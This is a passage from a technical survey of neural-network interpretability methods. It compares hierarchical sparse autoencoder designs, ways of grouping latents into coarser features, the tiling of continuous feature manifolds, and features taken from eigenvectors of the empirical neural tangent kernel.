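The MP-SAE encoder is designed for a structure called conditional orthogonality, in which features at different levels of a hierarchy have perpendicular directions but features at the same level can overlap. Suppose two sibling features have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and only one is present, with strength 1. The input's projection onto the absent sibling's direction is 0.5, so a one-step encoder needs a threshold to keep that sibling's latent inactive. An MP-SAE subtracts the correct sibling first, which leaves nothing in the input to activate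 the other latent.

Costa and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents into their children. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate but gave siblings negative similarities that were not in the data. The MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure unless the siblings were very similar. On four image models, it also explained more variance than other SAEs at the same L0.

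Choosing latents in sequence does not remove the incentive for absorption. With an absorbing dictionary, the encoder can reconstruct "short" in one step instead of two, because the combined direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ has a larger dot product with the input than $a$ does (1.41 instead of 1) and leaves no residual. The order of the steps also does not identify parents, because the encoder picks the latent that explains the most at each step, and a specific feature that is stronger than its parent is picked first.

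Later tests on a language model fit this calculation. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained MP-SAEs on GPT-2 Small. The MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction of any design they compared, but showed more splitting and absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs. Their latents were also harder to interpret. Costa and colleagues present the MP-SAE as a tool for studying one kind of structure, not as a better SAE in general.

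### Tree SAEs

Researchers often identify parent and child latents by checking whether the parent is active whenever the child is. Cao and colleagues call this activation coverage and argue that it is not enough. One latent in their experiments had no clear meaning but fired on about 20% of tokens, often enough to pass the test as a parent of most specific latents. Another latent, which responded to times such as "today" and "morning", passed as a parent of a latent for political words such as "Republican", even though it fired only weakly on those words.

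They therefore added a second test. They trained a linear probe to detect when the child latent fires and used the probe's direction as an estimate of the child concept's true direction $d^*$. The pair passes if the decoder directions of both latents are similar to $d^*$, so its score is the lower of the two similarities:

$$S(p, c) = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

This test would not be enough by itself. For a latent that responded to "Monday", a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" scored higher than the latent for times, but the prefix latent did not cover the same cases.

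The Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. Its latents are arranged in two or four levels, and each has at most one parent, at a lower-numbered level. A gate sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive, which guarantees activation coverage. The loss takes the form of the Matryoshka loss, with levels as prefixes, so the parents have to reconstruct part of the input without their children.

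Training also determines which parent gets which children. The algorithm adds up the reconstruction error on the inputs where each parent is active, then assigns child latents one at a time to the parent with the most error per child, counting the new one. If two parents have errors of 9 and 4, the first child goes to the first parent. The second does too, because $9/2$ is more than 4. The third goes to the second parent, because $9/3$ is less than 4. Only latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens can move to a new parent. A parent ends up with many children because it leaves a lot of error, which may or may not mean that its concept has many subtypes.

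Cao and colleagues compared Tree and Matryoshka SAEs for GPT-2 Small at three dictionary sizes, with the following results:

| Dictionary size | L0 | Splitting and absorption | Composition | Parent-child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 8 | Tree better | Tree better | Tree better |
| 24,576 | 32 to 80 | About equal | Matryoshka slightly better | Tree better |
| 49,152 | 64 | About equal | About equal | Tree better |

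The composition score is the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbor. The score for parent-child pairs is the share of candidate pairs in which both latents are among the five whose directions are most similar to the probe. The Tree SAE scored highest on this second measure, whether the pairs came from its own tree or from a search by activation coverage. At 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs.

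The Tree SAE does better on parent-child pairs partly because its training loss promotes the property that the score measures. The probe is also trained on the child latent's own activations, which the Tree SAE's gate limits to inputs where the parent is active. This could make the probe's direction more similar to the parent's. The absorption scores come from a separate test and are better evidence, but the Tree SAE leads on them only at the smallest size.

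Cao and colleagues report that the rigid structure produces more dead latents than other designs do, and that some of the tree's links still fail their test. They suggest a softer gate as a possible solution.

### Other designs

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train a series of SAEs together with the links that make latents in one SAE the parents of latents in another. An extra loss term and random changes to the latents during training strengthen the match between parent and child. They report meaningful hierarchies in several language models, with reconstruction and interpretability as good as in standard SAEs.

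*Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization* (Li and Ren, 2025) divides the dictionary into five groups and varies the sparsity penalty exponentially from group to group. The groups are not nested, so no group has to reconstruct the input on its own.

*From Organized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explores a probabilistic design called a "ladder" SAE, which has several sparse layers of different resolution and is meant to separate coarse concepts from fine ones. *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses random gates to decide which latents are active. This design is meant to reduce dead latents and measure uncertainty, not to find a hierarchy.

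### An independent comparison

Most of these results come from the designs' inventors, who used different tests. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six designs, including an ordinary TopK SAE as a control, under the same conditions. They used image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 (a Meta model trained on images without text) and Gemma 4 E2B (a small Google model that accepts images). Each SAE had about 6,144 latents and an L0 of 64, and they trained every version with three random seeds.

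For every design except the H-SAE, which has explicit links, they had to construct the hierarchy after training. They linked a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child was strongly active. They then removed very small groups, latents with too many children, and redundant links. The results for CLIP were:

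| Design | Variance not explained | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents with children | Latents at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Li and Ren's groups | 13.6% | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7% | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 6.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

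Grandien and colleagues also checked whether parents were more general than their children, since a large hierarchy is not necessarily a good one. They measured how similar the images that activate each latent are to one another. A parent for birds should activate on more varied images than its child for roosters.

The TopK SAE did well on this test, and the children of each parent were similar to one another. About a third of its latents therefore formed a sensible hierarchy, although its training did nothing to encourage one. Its weakness was that parents were often active without any of their children, and when a parent and child were both active, the strength of one was a poor guide to the strength of the other.

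The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity was the most successful of the hierarchical designs. Its parent and child latents were active together more often than those in the other designs, and it was the only design with many latents below the second level. For example, one latent responded to birds, its child to chickens, and that child's own children to roosters, hens and eggs. However, only the top two levels clearly differed in generality, and deeper levels were about equally specific.

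The version with nested dictionaries did worse than its results on Gemma 2 2B would suggest. Its parents were more general than their children only to the extent expected by chance. The smallest prefix in this experiment had 96 latents, compared with 2,048 in the experiment by Bussmann and colleagues. Hedging is stronger in small dictionaries, so the choice of prefix sizes may explain part of the failure.

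The H-SAE's parents were more general than their children in almost none of the pairs, whereas random pairs would score 50%. This may be because the design selects a child for every active parent, even when none fits. In a small test on Gemma's output vocabulary, Muchane and colleagues had found that the selected child was usually only weakly active. The H-SAE also lost its reconstruction advantage over the TopK SAE when it had no more latents than the TopK SAE, in total or active at once. It had only 361 parents here, compared with thousands in the language model experiments, so the comparison does not rule out better results at a larger scale.

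The MP-SAE produced no hierarchy for CLIP, probably because subtracting each latent's contribution makes similar latents less likely to be active together. Its dictionary may still contain general and specific features, because the procedure can find only pairs that are active together. When Grandien and colleagues linked MP-SAE latents by a different similarity measure, they got a hierarchy, but it had no clear meaning.

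All the designs that produced a hierarchy had some form of what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which a strongly active child lowers its parent's activation without reducing it to zero. The earlier calculation for a Matryoshka SAE predicts this under an L1 penalty. Most of the SAEs in this comparison limited the number of active latents instead, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. A gate does not prevent soft absorption, because it requires the parent to be active but not strongly active.

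Grandien and colleagues did not test Tree SAEs or activations from text, and their scores rely on similarity between image representations instead of human judgment.

### Found or imposed?

Every design fixes part of the hierarchy before training starts:

| Design | Fixed in advance | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | Number and size of the prefixes | Which features come first |
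| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | Number of active latents at each stage | Which latents are general |
| H-SAE | Two levels, children per parent, one active child | What parents and children represent |
| MP-SAE | One latent per step, strongest first | The directions |
| Tree SAE | Levels and their sizes, the gate | Links, and what the latents represent |

The parts of the hierarchy that are fixed in advance are not discoveries about the network. In a Tree SAE or an H-SAE, for example, a child is never active without its parent, whatever the network does. The learned parts might reflect the network, but they could also reflect the training data. Every comma in the data is a punctuation mark, whether or not the network uses a general feature for punctuation.

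One control that can separate these possibilities is a flat SAE, which shows how much of a hierarchy appears when the design doesn't encourage one. Grandien and colleagues found a substantial amount in their experiment, which is evidence against the view that these hierarchies are purely artificial. Their H-SAE result is evidence for it, because that design always produces a complete hierarchy, even one in which the children are less specific than their parents.

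Training a hierarchical SAE on a network with random weights would help to distinguish a hierarchy the model learned from one already present in its data. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same control to test stability across seeds. If the SAE found equally good parents and children in the random network, its hierarchy would not be evidence of anything the trained network had learned.

Bussmann and colleagues and Costa and colleagues used artificial data that contained a hierarchy, so their tests measured whether an SAE could recover it. Training the same designs on artificial data with independent features would test for false positives, by measuring how often they produce a hierarchy that does not exist in the data. A Tree SAE could pass this test by leaving its latents without parents, but an H-SAE could not, because each of its children belongs to a parent from the start.

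Plascencia proposes testing hierarchical SAEs on the artificial data that ordinary SAEs failed to decompose, including settings with no nested features. The test would take little computing, since training 3,300 ordinary SAEs on these data took less than 30 hours of GPU time. It would also check the assumption behind all these designs that an SAE's latents already correspond roughly to features and only need better organization.

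For SAEs with explicit links, researchers could also shuffle the children among the parents and train again with the links fixed. If the shuffled tree reconstructed activations and avoided absorption as well as the original, the original links would carry little information about the network. Training with several seeds would show whether the same links form each time. Grandien and colleagues found hierarchies of similar size across seeds, but such hierarchies can have entirely different links.

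The most direct control is to intervene in the network. If a model has a general punctuation feature, removing its direction should damage predictions that depend on what all punctuation marks have in common, but the model should still distinguish a comma from a period. Removing the comma direction should impair that distinction and leave the general predictions intact. A parent latent that passed this test would correspond to something the network uses, even if the SAE's design had determined the latent's place in the tree.

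## How are fine features grouped into coarser ones after training?

Researchers can train an ordinary SAE with a large dictionary and merge its latents afterwards, instead of building a hierarchy into the SAE. Each group of merged latents is then a coarse feature. This works with any existing SAE, but different merging rules can produce different groups. The groups are also hard to interpret when the coarse feature is continuous, like the time of day, because the latents may be arbitrary slices of it.

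### Three ways to group latents

Researchers have grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, by how often they fire together and by their effects on the network's output. (Meta-SAEs use decoder directions too, but they look for shared parts instead of sorting latents into groups.)

Suppose an SAE has four latents, for commas, periods, question marks and the word "why". The three rules could group them as follows:

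- **Decoder similarity:** If the network adds a general punctuation direction for every mark, the three marks have similar directions and form a group without "why".
- **Co-activation:** "Why" and the question mark often fire in the same sentence, so they form a group.
- **Effect on the output:** Periods and question marks make a capital letter more likely to come next, while commas make it less likely. The period and the question mark therefore form a group.

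The co-activation rule also depends on the length of text within which latents count as firing together. No two of these latents ever fire on the same token, so the rule would find no groups if applied to single tokens.

### Structure at three scales

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Geometry of Concepts* whether latents with similar decoder directions also tend to fire together. Using an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, they recorded which latents fired in the same 256-token block across 50,000 documents. They used these co-activations, not decoder directions, to sort the latents into groups they called lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

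The lobes also occupied different regions of the space of decoder directions. A classifier could predict a latent's lobe from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. Clusters based on decoder similarity matched the lobes, with agreement 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. These results are not due to chance, but the match may still be loose, because with thousands of latents even a modest association is highly significant. The lobes are also few and very broad, and the two rules can still disagree about small groups, as in the punctuation example.

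At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for "crystals", sets of four directions that form a parallelogram. A classic example is "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", where the step from "man" to "woman" should match the step from "king" to "queen". They found mostly noise among SAE latents, but clearer parallelograms in the model's own activations for known word pairs after removing directions for irrelevant properties such as word length. However, they chose which directions to remove using a method that separates known relations as well as possible, which makes clearer shapes likely.

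At the largest scale, PCA on the decoder directions gave eigenvalues that fell roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. The latents are therefore not spread evenly in all directions, but a power law has no gap to suggest a natural cutoff between coarse and fine structure.

### Feature families

Co-activation can also reveal parent and child latents within one SAE. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. They looked for feature families, each with a parent latent that activates often and several children that activate less often.

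One study counted the abstracts on which each pair of latents fired together and adjusted the counts for how often each latent fired. It kept the strongest links that formed a tree, pointed each link from the more common latent to the rarer one, and identified the families below each root. It then removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families.

A typical family had five to seven members. In the smallest astronomy SAE, the ratio of parent-child to child-child co-occurrence was about 11, so the children usually fired with their parent but not with one another. In the largest computer science SAE, the ratio was only 1.2. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that a language model could describe accurately.

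The method always keeps a tree of links and treats the more common latent as the parent, so it produces a tree even if the latents have no real hierarchy. The co-occurrence ratio and the descriptions are therefore better evidence of a hierarchy than the tree. O'Neill and colleagues also changed whole families at once to steer a search engine for papers. Reducing a family's activations worked better than having a language model rewrite the query, but increasing them did not. They suggest that increasing a general topic does not require increasing every subtopic.

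### Supernodes

Researchers who study how a model answers a particular prompt often group latents by their role in the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this. The method replaces parts of a language model with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse latents to predict a layer's output from its input. It then produces an attribution graph. The graph's nodes include the latents active on the prompt, and its links show how much each latent contributes to later latents and to the answer.

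A graph for a short factual question can contain thousands of latents, so researchers merge those with similar roles into supernodes. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on LessWrong, describes how they do this by hand. A researcher inspects examples that activate each latent, groups latents that seem to play the same role, and refines the groups by trial and error. This takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt.

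For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the supernodes might include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The right level of detail depends on the prompt. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) suggest in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that latents for neighboring southern states could share one supernode here while Texas keeps its own. A prompt about one of those neighbors would need a different grouping, so supernodes do not form a single hierarchy for the whole model.

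Patel and colleagues automated the grouping of latents into supernodes by giving a language model a written description of each latent. On 15 graphs that people had annotated, the automatic groups were about as easy to interpret as the human ones. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the method found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to describe the structure that earlier research had found.

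*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grouped neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their measured roles instead of by descriptions of them. It calculated which words in the prompt activated each neuron and which answers the neuron made more or less likely. Neurons that respond to the same words often have opposite effects on the answer, and grouping by input alone would put them together. *ADAG* therefore combines input and output similarity with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5.

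In the Dallas example, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. As expected, silencing a group related to Dallas and Texas reduced this to 52.7%, and silencing a group related to capitals made "Texas" the top answer. But the groups were not sharply separated, scoring 0.07 for 16 groups and 0.19 for 64 on a separation scale from −1 to 1. Arora and colleagues also had to choose the number of groups themselves.

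Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested supernodes by suppressing the latents for one state, its capital and a city in it, or some combination of these, and amplifying the corresponding latents for Texas. If the supernodes were correct, this swap should make the model answer "Austin". The automatic supernodes succeeded for 40 of the other 49 states, human supernodes for Texas succeeded for 38, and random sets of latents never did. Latents chosen only by their influence on the answer succeeded for at most 6.

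This is strong evidence that the groups capture something the model uses, but not that any one grouping is correct, because two very different groupings passed the test almost equally often. For the Dallas prompt, the human annotators put 21 latents into five supernodes, while the automatic method put 458 into eight.

### When the coarse feature is continuous

In all these examples, the fine latents are supposed to represent separate things, such as states or research topics. Some features instead vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week around a loop, with neighboring days next to each other. Representations of temperatures, years and colors also form smooth curves or surfaces. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold.

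An SAE can represent a manifold by tiling it, which means that each latent covers a small region. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius one. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point exactly, but most points need two of them. With more latents, the SAE can give each one a section of the circle and use only one at a time:

| Latents | Section covered by each | Active per input | Mean squared error | Mean sum of activations |
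|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None (they share the circle) | 2 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 3 hours | 1 | 0.050 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 90 minutes | 1 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 45 minutes | 1 | 0.003 | 1.00 |

Each doubling of the number of tiles cuts the error to about a quarter, while the code stays sparser than with four latents. Training therefore favors tiling the circle more finely in a large SAE. Each smaller tile, such as a latent for 3:00 to 3:45, is a narrower part of the same feature rather than a new concept, although the result looks like feature splitting.

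Bhalla and colleagues looked for tiling in five types of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Different latents covered different days of the week. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years with the same last digit, while others followed the decade. The tiles also overlapped, and reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions. They call this dilution. An SAE can therefore preserve the shape of a manifold even though no single latent represents all of it.

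### Can tiling use up a dictionary?

If finer tiles keep reducing the loss, an SAE might spend new latents on a few common manifolds instead of on rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modeled this as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

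$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it occurs. An ordinary feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second, but a manifold may gain a little from every extra tile. If the manifold is common enough, a small improvement on it can be worth more than the first latent for a rare feature.

The outcome depends on two rates. Let the probability of the $i$-th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on a manifold fall as $n^{-\beta}$. If every feature is a manifold and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as

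$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. Even one manifold can have a large effect. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs have this problem. The firing rates of latents in Gemma SAEs suggest that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7, if each latent matches one feature. For artificial data on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05, which would be low enough to cause the problem. But when the feature's strength also varied, putting the points at different distances from the center, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension, as in the four-latent solution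 for the circle. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strengths more realistic.

Very fine tiling should produce many latents with almost identical directions, so they also looked for such latents in real SAEs. They found few in Gemma but more in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where some may be duplicates. The results for Gemma and Llama are compatible because a few broad tiles, like those for days, need not have very similar directions. Together, these results suggest that tiling is common in language models but provide little evidence that it takes up most of a dictionary.

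*The Geometric Wall* (2026) provides indirect evidence that manifolds affect scaling. It compares 844 SAEs across all 68 layers of two Gemma models and relates the dimension and curvature of the activations to differences in how the SAEs' error falls. Six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a minimum error, and their minimum errors ranked in the order expected from the geometry. This is a correlation across layers, so other differences between the layers could also contribute.

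### Putting the tiles back together

Decoder similarity is a poor way to find the tiles of one manifold, because tiles far apart on it can point in very different directions. Simple co-activation can also miss them, because they rarely fire together. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent has a value $s_i$ of 1 when it fires and −1 when it doesn't, and the probability of a pattern is

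$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ fire together more often than the rest of the model predicts, and negative if they do so less often. The method treats strong couplings of either sign as links, so it can group tiles that never fire together.

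In a test with three latents each for colors, days and temperature, the couplings clearly separated the three groups, as did a measure of how often one latent fires when another does, but decoder similarity did not. When applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard regrouping as a workaround, because many latents contribute to several manifolds, which blurs the groups.

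A block-sparse featurizer avoids the need to regroup latents by learning the groups during training. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed several versions at the interpretability company Goodfire. The dictionary consists of blocks, each with a fixed number of directions, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here $S$ is the set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a vector of a few coordinates, which can be negative. The simplest version keeps the $k$ blocks whose $z_g$ has the largest norm. It limits the number of active blocks but not the number of directions used within a block. One block with two directions could therefore represent the whole time-of-day circle, with the norm of $z_g$ showing how strongly the feature is present and its angle showing the time.

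Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. This test favors blocks because the researchers built the data from the kind of structure that blocks assume.

Fel and colleagues therefore also compared how many bits each method needs to describe activations from DINOv3, an image model, at the same accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. For example, choosing 10 of 1,000 blocks takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 of 3,000 separate directions takes about 239. But larger blocks need more coordinates, which eventually cancels the saving. Blocks with two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. When the researchers allowed 16 directions per block, the average block used only about three.

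Earlier researchers had found separate neurons and SAE latents in InceptionV1 for curves at different angles. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a single block that covers all the angles, which suggests that the separate detectors each covered part of one feature. They also describe a block for pretzels in an image generator, where moving through the block produced pretzels with different twists and knots.

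These results come from image models, and Fel, Kowal and Byun do not expect blocks to suit every kind of network. A block with several dimensions does not have to contain a continuous feature, such as a curved surface. It could just as well contain three directions for "pet", "cat" and "dog".

### Telling a subtype from a tile

One way to distinguish subtypes from tiles is to check whether the fine latents fire together or one at a time. A photograph can show both a cat and a dog, in which case the latents for these subtypes both fire, and their strengths can vary separately. An event normally has only one time of day, so the latents that tile time fire one at a time or, near a boundary, in neighboring pairs, with one weakening as the other strengthens. An equal mixture of 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. would cancel out because the two times are on opposite sides of the circle that represents time of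 day.

If many different pairs of latents often fire together, that is good evidence that the latents represent separate features. In the largest computer science SAE, the children in a family fired together almost as often as they fired with their parent, so they are unlikely to be tiles of a single feature. Positive Ising couplings alone are not enough to show that latents represent separate features, because the four latents that share the time-of-day circle also fire in pairs.

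The absence of mixtures is harder to interpret. Commas and question marks are distinct kinds of punctuation, even though no token is both. The astronomy families, whose children rarely fired together, could therefore contain either exclusive subtypes or tiles of a continuous feature. To distinguish these, researchers can look for inputs that fall between two latents, which should be common if the feature is continuous and rare if the categories are exclusive. They can also retrain the SAE with a different dictionary size, which should move the boundaries between tiles but not the boundary between commas and question marks.

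Days of the week show why it helps to test the network's behavior as well. Each day is a distinct concept whose latent usually fires without the others, yet the days also have positions on a loop. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, but this could also happen between two unrelated categories. A stronger test would be to move from Monday to Wednesday and check whether the model predicts Tuesday on the way.

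## How can the top eigenvectors of a kernel matrix serve as features?

Researchers can also look for features without training an SAE by building a table of similarities between data points, called a kernel matrix, and treating its top eigenvectors as features. The main version so far uses the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), in which two inputs are similar if the same small changes to the network's parameters affect its outputs on both. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2026) found that the top eigenvectors of this matrix match known features in two arithmetic networks and grammatical features in a small language model.

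### From similarities to features

A kernel is a function that takes two data points and returns a number for how similar they are. Applying it to every pair in a dataset gives a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per data point. Suppose a kernel gives these similarities for four tokens:

| | comma | period | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| period | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
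| "cat" | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| "dog" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

An eigenvector of this matrix has four entries, one for each token. The top eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 9, gives all four tokens the same number. The second, with an eigenvalue of 5, gives 0.5 to each punctuation mark and −0.5 to each noun, so it can serve as a feature that separates punctuation from nouns. The remaining two both have an eigenvalue of 1. One separates the comma from the period, and the other separates "cat" from "dog".

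An eigenvector can also score an input outside the dataset. If $u_i$ is its entry for data point $x_i$ and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, the score of a new input $x$ is

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_i k(x, x_i)\, u_i$$

*Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent formula. A question mark with a similarity of 3 to the comma and the period, and 1 to the two nouns, would score 0.4 on the second eigenvector, close to the 0.5 of the other two punctuation marks.

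### The empirical neural tangent kernel

The eNTK compares inputs by their gradients. The gradient of a network's output on an input $x$ lists how much the output would change for a small change in each parameter. If $J$ is the matrix whose rows are the gradients for all the data points, then

$$K = JJ^\top, \qquad K(x, x') = \sum_\mu \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial W_\mu} \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial W_\mu}$$

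where $f$ is the output and $W_\mu$ are the parameters. A large positive entry means that a small parameter change chosen to raise the output on one input also raises it on the other. For a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient is the input itself, so the eNTK contains ordinary dot products. In a deeper network, the gradients also depend on the weights, so the similarities change as the network learns.

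Each eigenvector $u$ has a counterpart inside the network, the vector $J^\top u$, which has one number per parameter. A small step of the parameters in this direction changes the output on each data point in proportion to that point's entry in $u$. The eigenvector therefore describes a property of the inputs, and $J^\top u$ describes a direction in parameter space. (These directions are the eigenvectors of $J^\top J$, a close relative of the Fisher information matrix.)

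The eNTK can have as many useful eigenvectors as there are data points, provided the network has enough parameters, whereas PCA on a layer's activations gives at most one component per dimension. The eNTK's eigenvectors are perpendicular, like principal components, so they can still blend features that tend to occur together.

A network with several outputs has a separate gradient for each. Researchers can build a kernel for a single output, average the kernels of all the outputs, or build one large "flattened" matrix with a row for every combination of data point and output.

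### What the theory proves

The reason for using gradients comes from a theory of how networks learn. Suppose training minimizes the squared error between the outputs $f(x_i)$ and the labels $y_i$. If the parameters change only slightly, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output on any input by approximately

$$f_{t+1}(x) - f_t(x) \approx -\eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

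Each training example thus moves the output on $x$ in proportion to its error and its similarity to $x$. If the kernel stays constant, every step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With the four-token kernel and a learning rate of 0.1, each step leaves 10% of the error along the top eigenvector, 50% along the second and 90% along the other two. After ten steps, about 0.1% remains along the second eigenvector and 35% along the last two.

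Adding up all the steps, for a network whose outputs start at zero, gives the function it learns:

$$f(x) = K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\,y$$

Here $X$ is the set of training inputs. This method of prediction is called kernel regression. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) explain in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* that the result is a theorem for infinitely wide networks with a suitable initialization and a very small learning rate. The individual weights of such a network barely change during training, and the kernel keeps its initial value.

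Most networks used in practice are not in this regime, and their kernels change substantially during training. The empirical NTK hypothesis is that the same formula can still describe a trained network if the kernel is taken from the end of training instead of the start. Lin notes that experiments have supported this hypothesis in some cases, but nobody knows in general when it holds.

In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, then trained a linear model on the gradients of the finished network. The linear model classified 85% of images correctly, compared with 34% when the gradients came from the network before training. The trained kernel therefore contains a lot of useful information that the initial one lacks. But images slightly altered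 to fool the linear model were much less effective at fooling the trained network, which the researchers took as a sign that the two may rely on different features.

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) questions the original theorem's relevance to practical networks. It found that adding a layer to a network did not affect prediction error in the same way as making the matching change to the kernel. It also found that a kernel that does not account for training predicted about as well as the neural tangent kernel. These results weaken the case for the theorem in practice, but they are not direct tests of kernels computed after training.

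Even if the conjecture is true, the top eigenvectors preserve most of the network's output on the training data only if the labels lie mostly along them. This is because kernel regression gives each eigenvector a share of that output that depends on its similarity to the labels, regardless of its eigenvalue. Lin argues that when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, keeping only their eigenvectors should preserve most of what the network computes, but this doesn't follow from the eigenvalues alone.

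### Eigenvectors in image models and simple classifiers

Some evidence suggests that training moves the top eigenvectors towards the labels. Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer network to decide whether a point in a square lay inside a central disk. After some training, the circular boundary appeared in the top eigenvectors, and the 20th eigenvalue fell from 1.5% of the largest to 0.2%. In VGG19, a larger network for classifying photographs, the top 40 of 1,000 eigenvalues came to account for more than 70% of the total. The kernel also became more similar to one built from the class labels.

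Tsilivis and Kempe were among the first to treat individual eigenvectors as features. They split the kernel regression formula into a sum with one term per eigenvector:

$$f^{(j)}(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_j}\,K(x, X)\,u_j\,(u_j^\top y)$$

They then visualized each term by computing which pixel changes would alter it most. When the task was to tell cars from planes, the fourth term seemed to respond to an image's dominant color and the fifth to horizontal edges. The top terms looked similar across seven network architectures. These kernels came from infinitely wide networks, so they show which features follow from the architecture and the data, but not what a particular network learned.

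Loo and colleagues got less encouraging results for real trained networks. They computed the eNTK of their ResNet-18 on 500 images and generated pictures that matched each of the top four eigenvectors as closely as possible. Before training, the pictures looked like noise. After ordinary training, they showed some edges but were mostly uninterpretable. They clearly resembled the classes only after adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to images. However, generated pictures can look like noise even when the real images with the highest scores have something in common, so this test may underestimate how interpretable the eigenvectors are.

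### A network that adds numbers

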